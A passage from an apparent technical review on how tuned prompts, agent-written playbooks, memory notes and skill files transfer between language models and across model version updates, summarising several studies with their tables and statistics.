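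The third row is the native baseline behind the regret of −7.5 in the earlier table. The fourth is also a native search, since it tests every prompt on Haiku, but its proposer is as strong as the one in the cheap search. The cheap prompt's regret against the fourth row is +1.4, so the apparent advantage of transfer on this task came from the better proposer. The cheap search still reached almost the same score for about a ninth of the price.

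The largest win on HotpotQA also depends on a weak baseline. The transferred GEPA prompt scored 59.4 on Luna, 9 points above GEPA's native prompt for Luna, which scored 50.4. Even a prompt tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini scored higher than that native prompt, at 52.2. MIPROv2, with a different budget, found a native prompt for Luna that scored 57.1, and the transferred prompt leads that one by only 2.3 points.

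When GPT-4.1 Mini both scored and proposed the prompts, they transferred less well. Oved and colleagues ran them on Haiku and Luna for all four tasks. All eight transfers beat the seed, but only two matched the native prompt, both on Luna. The largest shortfall was 7.3 points, on HoVer with Haiku. Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3 8B, which also proposed its own prompts. Those prompts beat the seed but fell short of the native ones. A weak proposer can therefore write prompts that help other models, although a stronger one usually does better.

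The proposer and recipient can come from different companies. With Nano as the scoring model, Claude Sonnet 5's prompts scored about as well as GPT-5.5's, or better, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. On HoVer, Sonnet's prompts scored 5.4 points higher.

In the role experiment, a prompt's score on its source model did not predict poor transfer. The two prompts scored by Nano were within a point of each other on Nano but 15 points apart on Haiku. The searches with Qwen3-8B produced a milder case on HoVer, where prompts by GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than prompts by Sonnet 5 on Qwen3-8B but lower on GPT-4.1 Mini and Haiku. Anyone choosing among cheaply tuned prompts therefore needs to test them on the model that will run them.

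### More explicit prompts

Oved and colleagues suggest that scoring prompts on cheap models leads to more explicit prompts. A strong model can fill in what a vague instruction leaves out, so a search on that model gains little by clarifying the instruction. A weak model fails when an instruction is ambiguous, and the proposer responds by adding rules and edge cases. A strong model given the resulting prompt can easily follow the added detail.

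To check this, they compared 52 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt from a cheap search and one from a native search. The cheap search's prompt was longer in 40 pairs, with a median length ratio of 1.29. It also had a higher density of words such as "must" and "always" in 35 pairs, and of prohibitions such as "never" in 34.

One pair of prompts for IFBench shows the difference. Some IFBench tasks require the model to repeat the user's request word for word before answering. The prompt from the cheap search states this rule in six separate instructions, while Luna's native prompt covers it in a paragraph. The first prompt has 2,421 tokens in total, and the second has 1,522.

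These counts fit the explanation but don't establish it, because nobody varied how explicit a prompt was and measured the effect on transfer. The pairs differ in their proposers as well as their scoring models, and the role experiment suggests the proposer matters more. Sonnet 5 may write more detailed prompts than Haiku or Luna, whichever model does the scoring.

Both prompts in the IFBench pair also end with notes on particular validation examples. Luna's native prompt includes the birth date of the Harry Potter character Draco Malfoy because one of the examples asked about him. That prompt scored 94.7% on the validation examples and 64.8% on the test. Notes like these don't help any model with new questions, including the model the prompt was tuned for.

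### What the savings leave out

In the Claude and GPT groups, the most expensive native search cost 5.6 to 14 times as much as a cheap search with a paid scoring model on the same task. In the Gemini group it cost 25 to 54 times as much, because the larger Gemini models produce long reasoning for every validation question. On HotpotQA, the native search on Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $564.50 and the cheap search cost $10.50. The searches with Qwen3-8B cost about $2 or less, but this includes only the calls to the proposer, not the hardware that ran Qwen.

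The saving happens once, but a longer prompt costs more every time it runs. For HotpotQA on Haiku, the transferred prompt adds 840 input tokens per question, which uses up the $34.78 saving after about 50,000 questions, or about 277,000 if the provider discounts repeated text. In four of the 12 cases that Oved and colleagues calculated, the transferred prompt was no more expensive to run, so the saving is never used up. At the other extreme, the transferred prompt for LiveBench-Math led Haiku to write longer answers, which used up the saving after about 4,400 questions.

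The method also needs a cheap model that can do some of the task. If the scoring model fails every question, all prompts score zero and the optimizer cannot choose between them. A strong recipient model may also have little to gain from a transferred prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 63.5 on LiveBench-Math with the seed prompt and 61.1 with the transferred one. This result is not among the 48 because there was no native search on Sonnet 5.

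The name "upward transfer" can mislead too, since Oved and colleagues rank models by price, and the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four tasks with the same transferred prompt. They didn't test transferring prompts from an expensive model to a cheaper one, so their results can't show that transferring up is easier than transferring down.

### From a stronger model to a weaker one

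There is less evidence about the other direction. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts from small models transferred to larger ones and prompts from large models did worse on small ones. Their own results fit this pattern only loosely. The prompt from the weak Jev worked best on other models, and the prompt from the stronger Flash Lite made most of them perform worse. But the two prompts also differed in content, so we can't tell from one pair whether the content or the strength of the source model explains the difference.

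The largest loss is in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, where a grammar prompt tuned on Gemini cut Qwen3-8B's score from 50.74 to 23.64. The prompts differ partly because of how they were made. Each group of models had its own search, but all the searches started from the same prompt, which contained 25 categories of grammatical error and eight worked examples. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, with occasional guidance from a researcher, examined the errors and proposed one change at a time. It kept a change only if the overall score rose and the targeted type of error became less of a problem.

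For Gemini 3 Flash, the agent replaced the categories with a plain list of what to correct and what to leave alone, and wrote five new examples. For Qwen3-8B, it kept the categories and the original examples. The largest improvement for Qwen came from presenting those examples as a conversation between a user and the model instead of as part of the instructions, which the Gemini prompt did not do.

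Missing features are unlikely to explain a 27-point drop, though. Given a plain two-sentence instruction and one input sentence at a time, Qwen3-8B scored 45.61 on the development sentences. Adding the error categories to a prompt with examples lowered its score slightly, from 48.98 to 48.61. The score of 23.64 is so far below its score with the plain instruction that the model probably failed to handle the task's format, such as the batches of 15 sentences. The result is good evidence that a tuned prompt can fail badly on a small model, but it gives little reason to think Gemini's advice about grammar was wrong for Qwen.

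### Why the results differ

The choice of baseline explains some of the disagreement. Pandey and colleagues used a third baseline, a hand-written prompt. But the baseline can't explain the gap between Oved and colleagues' results and the chess study's, because both compared transferred prompts with the seed. The transferred prompts beat the seed 47 times out of 48 in Oved and colleagues' study and 31 times out of 49 in the chess study.

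A more likely reason is that the tasks left different amounts of room for improvement. In the IBM results, the transferred prompts beat the seed by 10 to 35 points on HotpotQA but by only 0.4 to 7.4 points on LiveBench-Math. On the chess puzzles, GEPA gained at most about two points on any model, even with a native search. When a native search gains so little, a transferred prompt can add little, and small differences between models can turn a gain into a loss.

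How much a transferred prompt helps also seems to depend on why the model had room to improve. HotpotQA requires an exact short answer, and Oved and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended not to give one unless told to. It scored 23.4 with the seed prompt and 58.0 with the transferred prompt. An instruction to answer briefly suits any model that would otherwise write too much, because all models are scored by the same rule. Worked examples that happen to suit Flash Lite have no such general use. Information about the task and its scoring will therefore probably transfer better than adjustments to one model's habits, but none of these studies tested this directly by transferring the two kinds of text separately.

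A strong proposer is not enough on its own. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest model in the chess study, wrote the instructions for all the chess models. BootstrapFewShot uses no proposer, so the losses caused by its examples are not evidence about proposers. The searches in the ANLI study were much shorter than IBM's, which ran between 1,839 and 7,051 evaluations each. With only 20 attempts on a task where wording makes little difference, a good proposer may not find anything that helps even the source model.

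Sample size limits what any single transfer result can show. Suppose a new prompt changes the correctness of 10% of the answers. With $n$ questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{n}}$$

With 36 questions, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points, so a difference of one question is not meaningful. With 400, it is 1.6 points. Distinguishing a three-point gain from no gain at two standard errors takes about 440 questions. The large gains on HotpotQA and IFBench are well over two standard errors, but most of the individual gains and losses on chess, ANLI and GPQA are not.

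## Agent-written playbooks and notes on a different model

A playbook sets out how an agent should work through a task, including what to check first, when to search again and when to stop. Because its rules come from one agent's mistakes, another model may not need them or may be unable to follow them. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (Lin, Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested such playbooks on three benchmarks.

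Lin and colleagues ran a source agent repeatedly on a set of tasks and collected the tasks it always failed or solved only sometimes. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, read the runs on those tasks and distilled them into a playbook of about 300 to 700 words of rules. After checking the playbook on the source agent's tasks, they put it unchanged into another agent's prompt. Most of the source agents were small Qwen2.5 models, so these playbooks aren't strictly self-written. They contain a stronger model's interpretation of a weaker agent's experience.

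One example, from runs of Qwen2.5-14B on customer service for a shop, is a rule to read the customer's profile and the order before changing anything. The rule is accompanied by the average number of such reads, which was 2.53 in successful runs and 1.14 in failed ones. The rule could help any agent that acts too early, but the averages describe only Qwen2.5-14B.

### Household tasks

In ALFWorld, an agent moves through a house described in text and has 50 steps to complete a chore, such as heating an egg and putting it on the counter. Lin and colleagues tested four playbooks on four models, in rooms from the training tasks and in new rooms. Claude wrote one playbook from Qwen2.5-7B's runs and one from Qwen2.5-32B's. GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed playbook and a compact one, both from the 7B model's runs.

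With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, the playbooks raised the score in all 24 cases where the recipient was not the source. The largest gain was 23.6 points, from 45.5% to 69.1%, for Qwen3-32B in new rooms. Much of the benefit came from runs that would otherwise have used up their 50 steps. In one task, the agent had to cool a pan and put it on the dining table. Without a playbook, it spent 34 steps searching cabinets and failed. With the detailed playbook, it checked the countertops and then the stove, and finished in 12 steps.

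Which model wrote the playbook seems to have mattered more than which model's runs it read. Averaged over all four models and both sets of rooms, Claude's two playbooks added 9.7 and 10.1 points, although Claude wrote them from different models' runs. GPT-5.4's two playbooks, both written from the 7B runs, added 15.4 and 12.2 points. GPT-5.4's detailed playbook is longer than either of Claude's, but its compact one is the shortest of the four, so length alone doesn't explain its lead.

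Lin and colleagues repeated the test at a sampling temperature of 0.3, at which the program sometimes picks a less probable token. The table shows the gains, in points, from GPT-5.4's playbooks in familiar rooms.

| Model | Detailed, greedy | Detailed, 0.3 | Compact, greedy | Compact, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (the source) | +6.9 | −16.0 | −0.1 | −22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +9.9 | +16.3 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
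| Qwen3-32B | +19.4 | +23.0 | +22.4 | +22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +22.4 | +25.0 | +22.8 | +23.4 |

The worst reversal is on Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose runs the playbooks came from, so transfer between models can't explain it. Without a playbook, that model's score hardly changed with temperature. With the detailed playbook, the share of its runs that reached the step limit rose from 58% to 80%. Of the 24 cases where a different model received the playbook, 22 still showed gains at the higher temperature, and the other two showed losses of 1.8 and 3.8 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the model's ability and the playbook's level of detail, but they didn't test why a small amount of randomness hurts performance so much.

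They also compared the detailed playbook with a prompt of similar length (4,191 and 4,001 bytes, respectively) containing five successful runs from the same source. On 148 games in new rooms, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 72.3% with the playbook and 61.5% with the examples (p = 0.014). The playbook drew on GPT-5.4's analysis, while a simple rule picked the examples. The result supports using a strong model to interpret the runs, but doesn't show that rules are better than examples in general.

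### Customer service in three industries

TAU2-Bench simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and the agent has to follow company policy while using the right tools. Lin and colleagues had Claude write nine playbooks, one for each combination of three Qwen2.5 source models and three industries. They call each combination of playbook, recipient model and industry a route. There are 81 routes within the Qwen2.5 family and 54 to models outside it.

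With 135 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about seven would appear significant even if no playbook had any effect. Holm's correction guards against this by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the $j$-th with

$$\frac{0.05}{135 - j + 1}$$

until one fails. The first has to be below 0.00037. One route passes, a 9.7-point gain on telecom tasks when Qwen2.5-7B used a playbook from the 14B model's runs. The next smallest p-value is about 0.00055, so the procedure stops there. That route is a 9.4-point loss on Qwen3-8B, also from a telecom playbook on telecom tasks.

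Some of the other 134 effects may also be real. Many of the estimates have 95% intervals more than ten points wide, so the experiment would usually miss a change of five points. On models outside the Qwen2.5 family, 35 of the 54 routes showed a gain, 17 a loss and two no change. All six playbooks lowered Qwen3-32B's score on shop tasks by 4.7 to 9.5 points, including two that came from shop tasks. That model already solved most of these tasks, so it had less to gain. But all six comparisons use the same baseline, and if that baseline score was unusually high by chance, every playbook would look harmful.

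Averaged over many routes in the Qwen2.5 family, playbooks improved performance by 3.34 points in their own industry and 1.62 in the other two, a difference of 1.72 points (95% interval 0.25 to 2.97). Each playbook's text was the same in every industry, so its length and format can't explain the difference. The gain in the other industries suggests that some of the advice is general, such as confirming a change with the customer before making it.

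A playbook written for one industry can also hurt performance in another. A telecom playbook led Qwen2.5-7B to send compensation to airline passengers who complained about a delay. On one such task, its success rate fell from 62% to 12%.

Lin and colleagues tested whether any long checklist would have the same effect by having Claude replace the specific rules in three playbooks with generic advice. Each placebo playbook kept roughly the length and layout of the original.

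| Playbook and recipient | No playbook | Playbook | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B shop playbook, Qwen2.5-14B on shop tasks | 55.2 | 62.6 | 57.1 |
| 14B telecom playbook, Qwen2.5-7B on airline tasks | 15.6 | 8.7 | 14.4 |
| 7B airline playbook, Qwen3-32B on shop tasks | 72.4 | 60.8 | 70.7 |

Scores with the placebos stayed within two points of the score without a playbook, so the specific rules probably caused both the gain and the losses. But Lin and colleagues picked these three routes to illustrate a gain and losses, so the result may not hold for the other 132.

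One recipient, Qwen2.5-14B, was also tested with a playbook written from its own runs, for comparison with the transferred playbooks. Every playbook in this comparison was tested in the industry it came from.

| Industry | No playbook | From 7B's runs | From 32B's runs | From its own runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 21.3 | 37.5 | 23.1 | 33.1 |
| Shop | 54.6 | 56.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| Telecom | 56.3 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 58.4 |
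| Average | 44.0 | 51.0 | 49.6 | 51.5 |

The average transfer gains are 7.0 and 5.5 points, and the regrets are only about 0.5 and 2 points, but the results differ between industries. The recipient's own playbook scored 10 points higher than the 32B playbook on airline tasks and 6.7 points higher than the 7B playbook on shop tasks. In the other four comparisons, the difference was within sampling error.

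### Web research with a longer context

The third benchmark, XBench-DeepSearch, consists of hard questions that require web research. Claude wrote the playbook from runs of Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for such research, that were limited to 32,000 tokens of context. Lin and colleagues then tested the playbook on that model and on Qwen3-32B, with context limits of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

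With the shorter context, the playbook changed Qwen3-32B's behavior only slightly. With the longer one, it had a large effect.

| Qwen3-32B with 128,000 tokens | No playbook | Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | 5.9 | 15.7 |
| All tool calls per question | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Runs that repeat an identical search | 17.3% | 39.3% |
| Runs that answer within ten tool calls | 78% | 30% |

On a question about the age gap between two Olympic sisters, the agent with the playbook answered after three tool calls in the short context. In the long context, it made 100 calls without stopping, many of them near-duplicates. The extra work brought little benefit, and average accuracy was 45.3% without the playbook and 46.7% with it. The paper reports inconsistent results for solving a question at least once in three attempts, with a six-point loss in one comparison and a four-point gain in another.

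The playbook's advice on when to stop may have suited a short context. But a playbook written from Qwen3-32B's own failures raised tool calls even more, to 36.1, also without improving accuracy. The longer context also had much less effect on Tongyi DeepResearch, whose tool calls rose by 9% with the playbook. Qwen3-32B may therefore follow advice to keep checking too literally when it has room for more checks. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it covered only two models and one transferred playbook.

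### What a playbook takes for granted

Lin and colleagues attribute their results to assumptions built into a playbook about the workflow, the recipient's ability, the sampling settings and the budget for a run. The playbook helps if these assumptions hold in the new setting and can do harm if they don't. The industry comparison and the unwanted compensation both support the part about workflow. The evidence on ability is less consistent, because larger models gained more on ALFWorld but Qwen3-32B lost on shop tasks.

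The problem with this account is that two settings always differ in some way, so it is easy to find a broken assumption after a failure. A better test would change one assumption at a time. For example, researchers could remove the compensation step from the telecom playbook and rerun the airline tasks, or rewrite only the stopping rule for a longer context. Before running the routes, they could also predict which will gain and which will lose.

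Lin and colleagues tried a limited version of such a prediction with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided in advance to raise an alert if a playbook added more than five tool calls per question. It added 0.26 in a small trial and 4.86 in the full test. The small trial correctly predicted that the full test would not raise an alert, but it gave almost no indication of the full increase, which more than quadrupled the number of calls.

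### Notes and records

Agents also store facts, such as a project's deadline or a user's preferences. Facts are easier to test than procedures because questions about them have correct answers. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) uses 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers are random codes, so a model couldn't know them from training. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each stored the histories in two ways, then answered questions from its own store and from the other model's.

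In the first format, the model wrote free-form notes of up to 128 KiB. In the second, a schema fixed the fields of each record and the model supplied only the values, as in "project A – deadline – Friday". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Stored text | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's notes | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen's notes | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Llama's records | 84.6 | 98.8 |
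| Qwen's records | 84.5 | 98.8 |

Scores barely depended on which model wrote the records, but they did depend on which model wrote the notes. Both models answered about 47% of questions correctly with Qwen's notes. With Llama's notes, Qwen scored 13.3 points lower and Llama 9.9 points lower. Goyal and Ray's description of notes as strongly coupled to the model that wrote them is true of the notes' quality, but the table gives little sign that a model uses its own notes better. On average, a model scored 42.4% with its own notes and 40.7% with the other's.

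Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether a swap lowers performance by more than five points on average. It didn't, because the large effects of swapping in each direction canceled out. But an operator who replaces one model with another swaps in only one direction, so the average is of little use to them.

The loss comes mainly from what the writer leaves out. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%, although Llama's took up more space. To locate the loss, Goyal and Ray first gave the reader the exact note for each question, then the original event. They attribute 80% of the shortfall from a perfect score to writing, 6% to finding the right note, and 14% to the reader and the difficulty of the question. When Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Llama's rewrites of Qwen's notes lowered accuracy more,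 partly because Llama often dropped the exact codes.

The records did well partly because Goyal and Ray designed the schema around the kinds of events the questions cover. A real agent can't predict what someone will ask, and a schema has no place for facts nobody expected. The models also read the records by a different method, so the higher scores don't come from the format alone.

The other two formats keep the original text. Llama scored 71% and Qwen scored 91% when they read the whole history. Searching the history for relevant passages gave only 53% to 56%, because the search missed the evidence about 40% of the time. The search format also depends on the embedding model, which turns passages into vectors. After that model was upgraded, re-embedding every passage raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but re-embedding half of them raised it by only 5 points. The system gave no error when it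 mixed incompatible vectors.

Keeping the original history also makes it possible to replace bad notes. Qwen rebuilt its notes from the history well enough to reach 90% of its usual score in 34 of 48 cases. Rewriting the old notes without the history never reached that level. Llama failed in all 48 cases even with the history, because it ran out of output space.

### Translating notes between models

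In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for a model reading its own notes. They had seven models store evidence for questions that require several documents, then had every model answer from every other model's notes. When the same model wrote and read the notes, F1 was 13.7 points higher on HotpotQA and 25.9 points higher on a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA.

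These results come from only 34 questions per benchmark, though the gaps look too large for sampling error alone. The task may explain the difference from Goyal and Ray's result. A fact in a history is either in the notes or missing, while notes on unfinished reasoning may mention a next step without explaining it. The model that wrote them might be more likely than another model to continue in the same way, but neither group tested this explanation.

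Their system, RoMem, puts two small trained models between the writer and the reader. The first turns the writer's notes into neutral evidence, and the second presents that evidence in a form meant to suit the reader. For one question, it gave a small GPT model a short list of facts and told Claude to work through the facts as a chain. With RoMem, models no longer had an advantage when reading their own notes, and average F1 nearly doubled on both benchmarks, reaching 57.3 on HotpotQA and 75.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

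Better wording is probably only part of the reason. In the paper's worked example, a model wrote that a film director's birth year was missing, although it was in the retrieved text. RoMem's first component, which had access to that text, added the year. In a test on 159 HotpotQA questions, F1 fell from 65.8 to 60.4 without the second component and to 45.5 without the first. This fits Goyal and Ray's finding that content is a bigger problem than style, although RoMem also did much worse when it had no description of the models it served.

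Some failures also don't show up in the averages. Yang, Shen and colleagues found that RoMem improved a reader's worst result over three sequences of models for only four of six readers on HotpotQA and three of six on 2WikiMultihopQA. On questions like those it was trained on, RoMem generally helped with models it hadn't encountered in training. It has not been tried on long tasks with tools.

### Skill files on other models

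Several groups have moved agents' skill files to new models. *SkillRevise* (2026) reports all three scores needed to calculate transfer gain and regret. Its source model, GPT-5.5, produced skills for 57 tasks that it then solved, and four other models used the same files. The native column shows each model's score with skills revised for that model.

| Recipient | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Native | Transfer gain | Regret |
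|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1 | 57.9 | 71.9 | +29.8 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.6 | 47.4 | 66.7 | +22.8 | 19.3 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 57.9 | +5.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.5 | 19.3 | 45.6 | +8.8 | 26.3 |

All four models gained from the transferred skills, but did much worse than with their own skills. This gap is especially notable because the choice of tasks favored GPT-5.5's skills. *SkillRevise* attributes the variation among models to how well each one follows GPT-5.5's habits in using tools and checking results.

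Regret was much smaller in *CoEvoSkills* (2026), where GPT-5.2 scored 65.0% with skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.8% with its own. The Opus skills raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and five other models by about 35 to 44 points. How a skill is written can matter as much as which model writes it. In *OpenSkill* (2026), Opus 4.6 used three methods to write skills for four weaker models. Skills from two of the methods transferred reasonably well, but those from the third, AutoSkill, did worse than no skill.

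A stronger source model doesn't guarantee a better skill. *SkillGen* (2026) found that, on ALFWorld, skills from Qwen2.5-7B helped other models most. Across 120 transfers, 42% raised the score by more than five points and 30% lowered it. Some of the rest couldn't change the score because the method had already withdrawn the skill. In *MemCollab* (2026), lessons from a 32B model's runs lowered a 7B model's score on math problems. Lessons from comparing both models' attempts raised the 7B model's score from 52.2% to 67.0%, perhaps because the comparison filtered out habits that suit only one model.

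Combining experience from several models may help in a similar way. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills based on several models' runs, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% with skills based on one model's runs. The improvement may come from the variety of the runs, or from their number if the combined set was larger.

### Differences from optimized prompts

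Agent-written playbooks and notes have transferred less consistently than the best optimized prompts. Oved and colleagues' transferred prompts almost always beat the seed prompt and came close to native prompts. Lin and colleagues' playbooks helped in about two-thirds of cases outside the Qwen2.5 family, much like the transferred prompts in the chess study. The regrets in *SkillRevise* are several times larger than any in Oved and colleagues' main comparison.

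The tasks probably explain part of this. Many of the optimized prompts told a model what form of answer the scorer expected. A playbook also affects which tools an agent uses, in what order and how often, so its effect depends more on what the receiving model would have done without it. An agent can also follow a bad rule many times in one run, as the repeated searches show. Measuring only the final answers would have missed most of that damage.

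The methods also differ in selection, since an optimizer compares many prompts on the same examples, while Lin and colleagues checked a finished playbook on the source's tasks. But selection on one model doesn't ensure a good result on another. *SkillAdam* (2026) moved skill files tuned on GPT-5.5 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, which reached on average 81.3% of GPT-5.5's score with SkillAdam's files and 76.2% with SkillOpt's. Much of the shortfall may come from the smaller model's ability, so these ratios don't measure regret. No study here tested an optimized prompt and an agent-written playbook from the same traces on the same new model, so the effect of how the text was made can't be separated from the effect of the task.

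## What model updates do to stored prompts, and how prompts are re-derived

A stored prompt often stays in use longer than the model it came from. In the transfers described so far, someone chose which model would receive the prompt. When a provider updates a model, the prompt passes to a newer version of the source model, and the operator may have little control over when this happens.

Updates come in three forms. In a silent update, the provider changes the weights behind a model name but keeps the name. In an announced upgrade, the provider releases a new version under its own name and keeps the old one running, so an operator can test a prompt on both before switching. In a forced retirement, the provider shuts the old version down on a fixed date. After a retirement, and often after a silent update, nobody outside the provider can run the old version, so operators can compare the two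 versions only if they saved the old one's answers beforehand.

### Accuracy after an update

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models changed quickly enough in 2022 and 2023 to show how model updates affect a fixed prompt. By November 2023, OpenAI had silently updated gpt-3.5-turbo twice. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) ran four hand-written prompts on five GPT-3.5 models, four of which OpenAI had already scheduled for retirement. Each prompt asked the model to label a piece of online text as toxic or non-toxic. The table shows the accuracy of three of the prompts on 1,000 public comments, with the models in order of release.

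| Model | Short instruction | Detailed instruction | Short instruction and two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 80.3 | 86.1 | 82.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 86.2 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | 76.7 | 91.5 | 73.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, June 2023 | 67.1 | 92.8 | 77.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 68.8 | 73.3 | 82.0 |

The silent update from the March to the June version lowered the short instruction's score by 9.6 points and raised the score of the prompt with examples by 4.1. The detailed instruction did best on the first four models but scored 8.7 points below the prompt with examples on the fifth, so a developer who had picked it as the best prompt would have had to choose again.

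Ma and colleagues treated all ten pairs of models as possible updates, including pairs that skip versions. Across the four prompts and two datasets, accuracy fell in 58.8% of cases. For the four updates between consecutive models, accuracy fell in half of the cases (16 of 32).

Some of these swings probably reflect changes in the models' defaults more than in their ability. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, better than any model in the table. An update that makes a model less likely to label text toxic raises the score on such a set and can lower it where toxic text is common. This would explain why moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised the score by 11.8 points on average for the public comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on a set of GitHub discussions, where 74 of 174 were toxic.

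A model's defaults also determine how it handles whatever a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, with 20 for each task. Each prompt stated only ten of its task's requirements. The models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements in at least 98% of their answers. They were good at meeting unstated requirements about format but much worse at meeting conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather.

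Yang and colleagues then ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3 70B. Compliance with most requirements held steady or improved after an update, but it got worse in 22.9% of cases. With about 100 test examples per task, a loss of a few points could be noise, but large losses are less likely to be. Compliance dropped by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements a prompt left unstated, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Even the modest update of GPT-4o from May to August 2024 made the model 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim.

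An optimizer is unlikely to add a rule for something its source model already does, because the rule wouldn't raise the prompt's score. Yang and colleagues built an optimizer that chooses which requirements to state, and its prompts were 43% shorter. Such a prompt is efficient on the current version but relies more on that version's defaults. Stating every requirement is also risky, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as the prompts listed more of them.

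### Right answers that turn wrong

A model update can raise average accuracy while making many individual answers worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The table sorts the questions by whether each model got them right. The number of newly right answers was calculated from the other figures and could be off by one.

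| | Right with Qwen3 | Wrong with Qwen3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with Qwen2.5 | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| Wrong with Qwen2.5 | 428 | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| Total | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

After the update, 428 wrong answers became right and 365 right answers became wrong, a net gain of 63. The 365 were 29.3% of the answers that had been right. Average accuracy rose only from 41.5% to 43.6%, so comparing the averages alone would not show that 793 answers had changed between right and wrong.

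Sheng and Lu repeated this for five updates of small open models on six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but in all 30 some answers that had been right became wrong. The share of right answers lost ranged from 2.6%, for Qwen on grade-school math, to 55.2%, for Mistral on harder math, where the update still raised average accuracy by 1.8 points.

The wide range suggests that many of the lost answers were unstable before the update. Qwen2.5 already solved nearly all of the grade-school problems and lost few of them. On MMLU-Pro the models answered without reasoning, and the losses fell mostly on questions where the old model had been unsure. Slightly rewording the prompt might have changed many of the same answers without an update, but Sheng and Lu didn't run that comparison. But uncertainty doesn't explain all the losses. In Ma and colleagues' study, 63.8% of the lost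 answers came from cases where the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (October 2026) tested two fixed prompts on successively newer models. Each prompt tells a model to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and human grades are treated as correct. With the simpler prompt, called UMBRELA, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other. The last Gemini Flash update, from 3.7 to 3.8, changed only 2.3% of the grades from right to wrong.

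Yu and colleagues describe their rates as shares of the older model's correct grades, but the numbers are only consistent as shares of all grades. They report a 28.0% loss for the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. If GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time, losing 28% of its correct grades would lower agreement by at most 16 points, but agreement fell by more than 20. As a share of all grades, a 28.0% loss means that GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the grades GPT-4o Mini had got right.

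One response is to send risky questions back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending back 10% of the questions, chosen using signals such as the new model's confidence. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. The method also stops working once the old model is retired.

### Tuned and agent-written prompts across versions

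No published study appears to have tracked an optimizer-made prompt or an agent's playbook through successive versions of one model, though a few experiments come close. Studies of model updates mostly use prompts that people wrote or assembled from lists of requirements. Research on tuned prompts mostly tests how well they transfer between different models.

Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Contrastive Prompts*, tested prompts tuned for Claude 3 Haiku on Claude 3 Sonnet. They call this a new model version, but the two models are different sizes from the same generation. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) moved tuned soft prompts, which are vectors rather than words, between versions of a model that finds objects in images. They beat the untuned baseline on 13 of 20 datasets, by 2.9 points on average, and lost on the other seven, by 3.1.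 The vectors also worked better on the new version than a plain-language description of them, so the claim that a soft prompt only suits its own model seems too strong.

Yu and colleagues' second prompt, EXAM, contains the closest thing to agent-written text. For each search query, the oldest model in a family wrote a set of questions that a good passage should answer, and all later versions graded passages with those same questions. In both Gemini families, every later version matched human grades exactly more often than the model that wrote the questions, although the correlation with human grades mostly stayed level or fell. In the Qwen family, agreement on one dataset dropped from 47.9% to 15.2% with Qwen3-8B, then rose to 56.4% with the next version, Qwen3.5-9B. The questions can't have been useless, since 56.4% was the family's best result.

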